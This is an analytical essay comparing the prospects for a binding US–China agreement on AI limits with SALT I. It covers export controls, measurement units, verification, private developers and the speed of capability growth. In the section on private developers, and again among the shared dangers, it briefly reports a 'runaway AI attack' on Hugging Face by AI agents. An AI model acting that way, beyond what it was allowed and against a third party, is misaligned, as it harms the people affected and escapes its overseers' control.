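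The two leaders also disagree about where rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and its foreign ministry repeated this two days after the September announcements, when a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This disagreement would probably not prevent negotiations, since China is also willing to talk bilaterally, but it makes it harder to see which government would propose a binding limit first.

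### Shocks and elections

A crisis over Taiwan is the event most likely to delay AI talks as the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island, and in Shenzhen Xi warned Trump to avoid "major setbacks" over it. Smaller disputes have been less disruptive. Bessent said that spying allegations connected with the American chipmaker Nvidia did not come up when the leaders met.

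A change of president has already delayed the AI talks longer than it delayed SALT. Nixon's delegation opened talks 301 days after he took office. Trump's officials held their first AI session 608 days after his second inauguration, resuming discussions that Biden's officials had begun.

Talks could also outlast Trump's presidency. If formal talks on a limit had opened on 6 December 2026 and lasted 921 days, like those of SALT I, they would end on 14 June 2029, nearly five months after his term ends on 20 January. His successor might want to review the American position, as Nixon did, and the Chinese side might slow down well before the election for the same reason that Moscow lost interest in Johnson.

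### Chips and linkage

Kosygin and Nixon both tied missile talks to the Vietnam War, which had little to do with missiles. The corresponding dispute in AI is over American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This dispute is much harder to separate from the talks, because developers train and run their models on those chips.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A few days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The leaders met anyway, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export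 controls remained unresolved.

The summits have been peaceful partly because the governments keep such questions off the agenda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade board created in May deals with "non-sensitive goods" and leaves out advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls. Those omissions don't prevent a deal on soybeans, but negotiators could hardly write a limit on AI without discussing the computing power behind it.

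Washington could try to trade chips for limits on AI, as it traded Safeguard for limits on Soviet missiles. But selling China better chips would increase its capacity to train the models the agreement was supposed to limit, whereas giving up Safeguard did not improve Soviet missiles. Chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. The most advanced one China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent reported that China had ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chips.

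Scott Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI discussions. This gives the AI talks the attention of senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could stop both, and the tariff truce was still unsettled in late November.

### Nobody has agreed what to count

The SALT I delegations could count missile launchers from the start. They argued for a year about whether to count American aircraft in Europe too, but both knew what a launcher was and roughly how many the other side had. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have several possible units to count, all of them flawed.

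| What to limit | How to count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Number and speed of chips, multiplied by running time | Better methods get more capability from the same computation |
| Advanced chips | Sales records and visits to data centres | Chips have many harmless uses, and customers can rent them abroad |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Developers can hide abilities or prepare for the tests |
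| Military use | Rules about which decisions need a human | Outsiders cannot see who or what made a decision |

Even well-informed people are far apart, as an exchange between two American companies shows. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

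Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking or research without changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

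A limit on any single measure of AI would encourage developers to improve whatever that measure left out, as SALT I's cap on launchers encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to put multiple warheads (MIRVs) on each missile.

The exchange is also somewhat encouraging, since Anthropic published its own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question. During SALT, by contrast, Soviet officers would not let their own diplomats hear the details of Soviet missiles. But Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same country and were writing publicly about a voluntary arrangement. For a US–China agreement, Chinese developers would also have to accept the measure, and both governments would have to trust it enough to put it in a binding text.

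The governments have not settled even much simpler definitions. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The different names are harmless in a dialogue, but under a binding limit lawyers would have to decide whether "super intelligence" covers every AI system or only the most capable ones.

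Negotiators might avoid the problem as Kissinger did in January 1971, by freezing something visible and postponing the rest. For instance, they could ban building new data centres above a certain size. But owners could still fill existing buildings with better chips, just as the US Air Force put Minuteman IIIs into old silos.

### Checking from outside

A satellite can photograph a large data centre, with its cooling equipment and power lines, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. A centre training a dangerous new model may look the same from above as one answering customers' questions. The finished model is a file, which its owner can copy to another building.

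In SALT I the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited what their satellites could see. If the United States and China did the same, they would limit buildings and perhaps chips. Anything stricter would need inspectors, or devices attached to the chips to record how they are used. The Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections at its missile bases until a 1987 treaty, fifteen years after SALT I. Inspectors in a data centre would be at least as unwelcome, because they might learn commercial secrets as well as military ones.

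Released models are much easier to check. American officials can test a Chinese model by using it, and Chinese officials can test an American one unless its developer blocks access. Each side could therefore partly verify an agreement about release without inspectors. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent similarly said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

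But such a rule would not cover models a company keeps for its own use or gives only to its government, and those may well be the most capable.

### Private developers and approval

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they limited in 1972. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a limit on development would have to bind those companies as well as the government. Bessent has so far put the responsibility on the companies. After a runaway AI attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, he blamed OpenAI's management, not its AI agents, and said that such companies could slow their research whenever they liked.

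How long approval would take therefore depends on what the agreement limits. Trump could order the American armed forces to keep a human involved in major operations, and he could promise this to Xi in an executive agreement without asking Congress for a vote. That would take days, whereas SALT I took 130 days. Limiting private research this way would be much harder, because he would need authority from an existing law or a new one, and the companies could lobby against it or sue.

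The rule that required Nixon to seek Congress's approval in 1972 applied to limits on armaments. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a commercial AI model is an armament. An agreement that relied only on the president's authority would be easy for the next president to abandon, and Chinese negotiators would know this. In China, approval would be a formality, as it was in Moscow, if Xi wanted the agreement.

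### The case that it could go faster

Trump and Xi meet far more often than Nixon and Brezhnev did. They met in May, September and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December. Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The date of the Nixon–Brezhnev summit helped to finish SALT I, and Trump and Xi have a summit every few months.

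The results so far are modest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups and the planned agreement on military crisis communications. After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings. China may also want summits for other reasons. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that Beijing was trying to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

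Frequent summits may weaken the effect of a deadline. In May 1972 the SALT negotiators had texts that were nearly finished and one obvious occasion for signing them. American and Chinese officials have no draft to finish, and if they miss a summit in November they can aim for the one in December. Still, leaders who meet this often could settle a dispute quickly once their officials had defined it. That was difficult in 1967, when Johnson waited months for letters from Kosygin.

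Alarm about recent models is a better reason for optimism. The September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Bessent has also named dangers that both governments share, including runaway AI agents and attacks by people who work for neither state. A serious AI accident could speed up an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis sped up the test ban. But negotiators had already been working on the test ban for years, while the American and Chinese governments would have very little prepared if an accident happened in early 2027.

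The agreements most likely to come quickly would restrict uses of AI that neither government wants. The obvious example is a binding promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, since the leaders of both countries have already stated this principle once. The two countries could perhaps complete that agreement in months because it would demand so little of them. It would be worth having, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check.

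### The argument against limits

Some of the people who would negotiate a limit doubt that there should be one. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. On this view, a limit would hold back the country with better intentions, and if nobody could verify it, only honest governments would obey it. It would also delay any benefits of the technology.

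The point about verification is the most convincing, and it is a good reason to reject any limit that nobody can check. The argument about leadership is weaker, because a lead may help against a hostile Chinese model but gives no protection against an accident with an American one. Bessent himself held an American company responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If China responds to the American lead by working faster, as McNamara expected Moscow to respond to an ABM system, both countries may have more powerful systems and less time to make them safe.

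No experiment could settle this in advance, and none could in 1967. It matters for forecasting that the sceptics include the American president. Nixon wanted an agreement on missiles and argued about its terms, whereas Trump has so far wanted only a dialogue.

### What 921 days would mean for AI

Even willing negotiators would have to cope with how fast AI changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks.

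A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so formal talks as long as those of SALT I would span about eight doublings, a 256-fold increase. If a model could do 27 hours of work when the delegations first met, its successor would be able to do about 6,900 hours, or roughly three and a half years of full-time work, when they signed. That figure would more than double again during the 130 days of approval.

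The trend may not last, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, so these numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. But even if progress were half as fast, the same talks would still span about four doublings, a sixteenfold increase.

MIRVs were slow by comparison. By SIPRI's figures, the number of independently targetable warheads on American missiles grew about 2.4-fold in the three years to mid-1972, which is a doubling about every 28 months. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow by the same proportion in under five months. (Counting warheads is not the same as measuring ability, so this compares only the speed of change.)

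A fixed ceiling could therefore be out of date before anyone signed it. If the delegations opened by proposing a ceiling of sixteen times the current time horizon, developers would reach it after about 440 days, with the talks less than half finished. The governments would then have to raise the ceiling or make companies withdraw models they were already using.

The two governments could avoid this by agreeing to a temporary halt while they negotiated, as Kissinger proposed for new ICBM launchers in January 1971. But they would have to agree on how to define and check the halt itself, and both would have to stop before they knew what they would get in return. They could also write rules for systems nobody has built yet, as the ABM Treaty did for future missile defences, though those rules became the most disputed part of the treaty.
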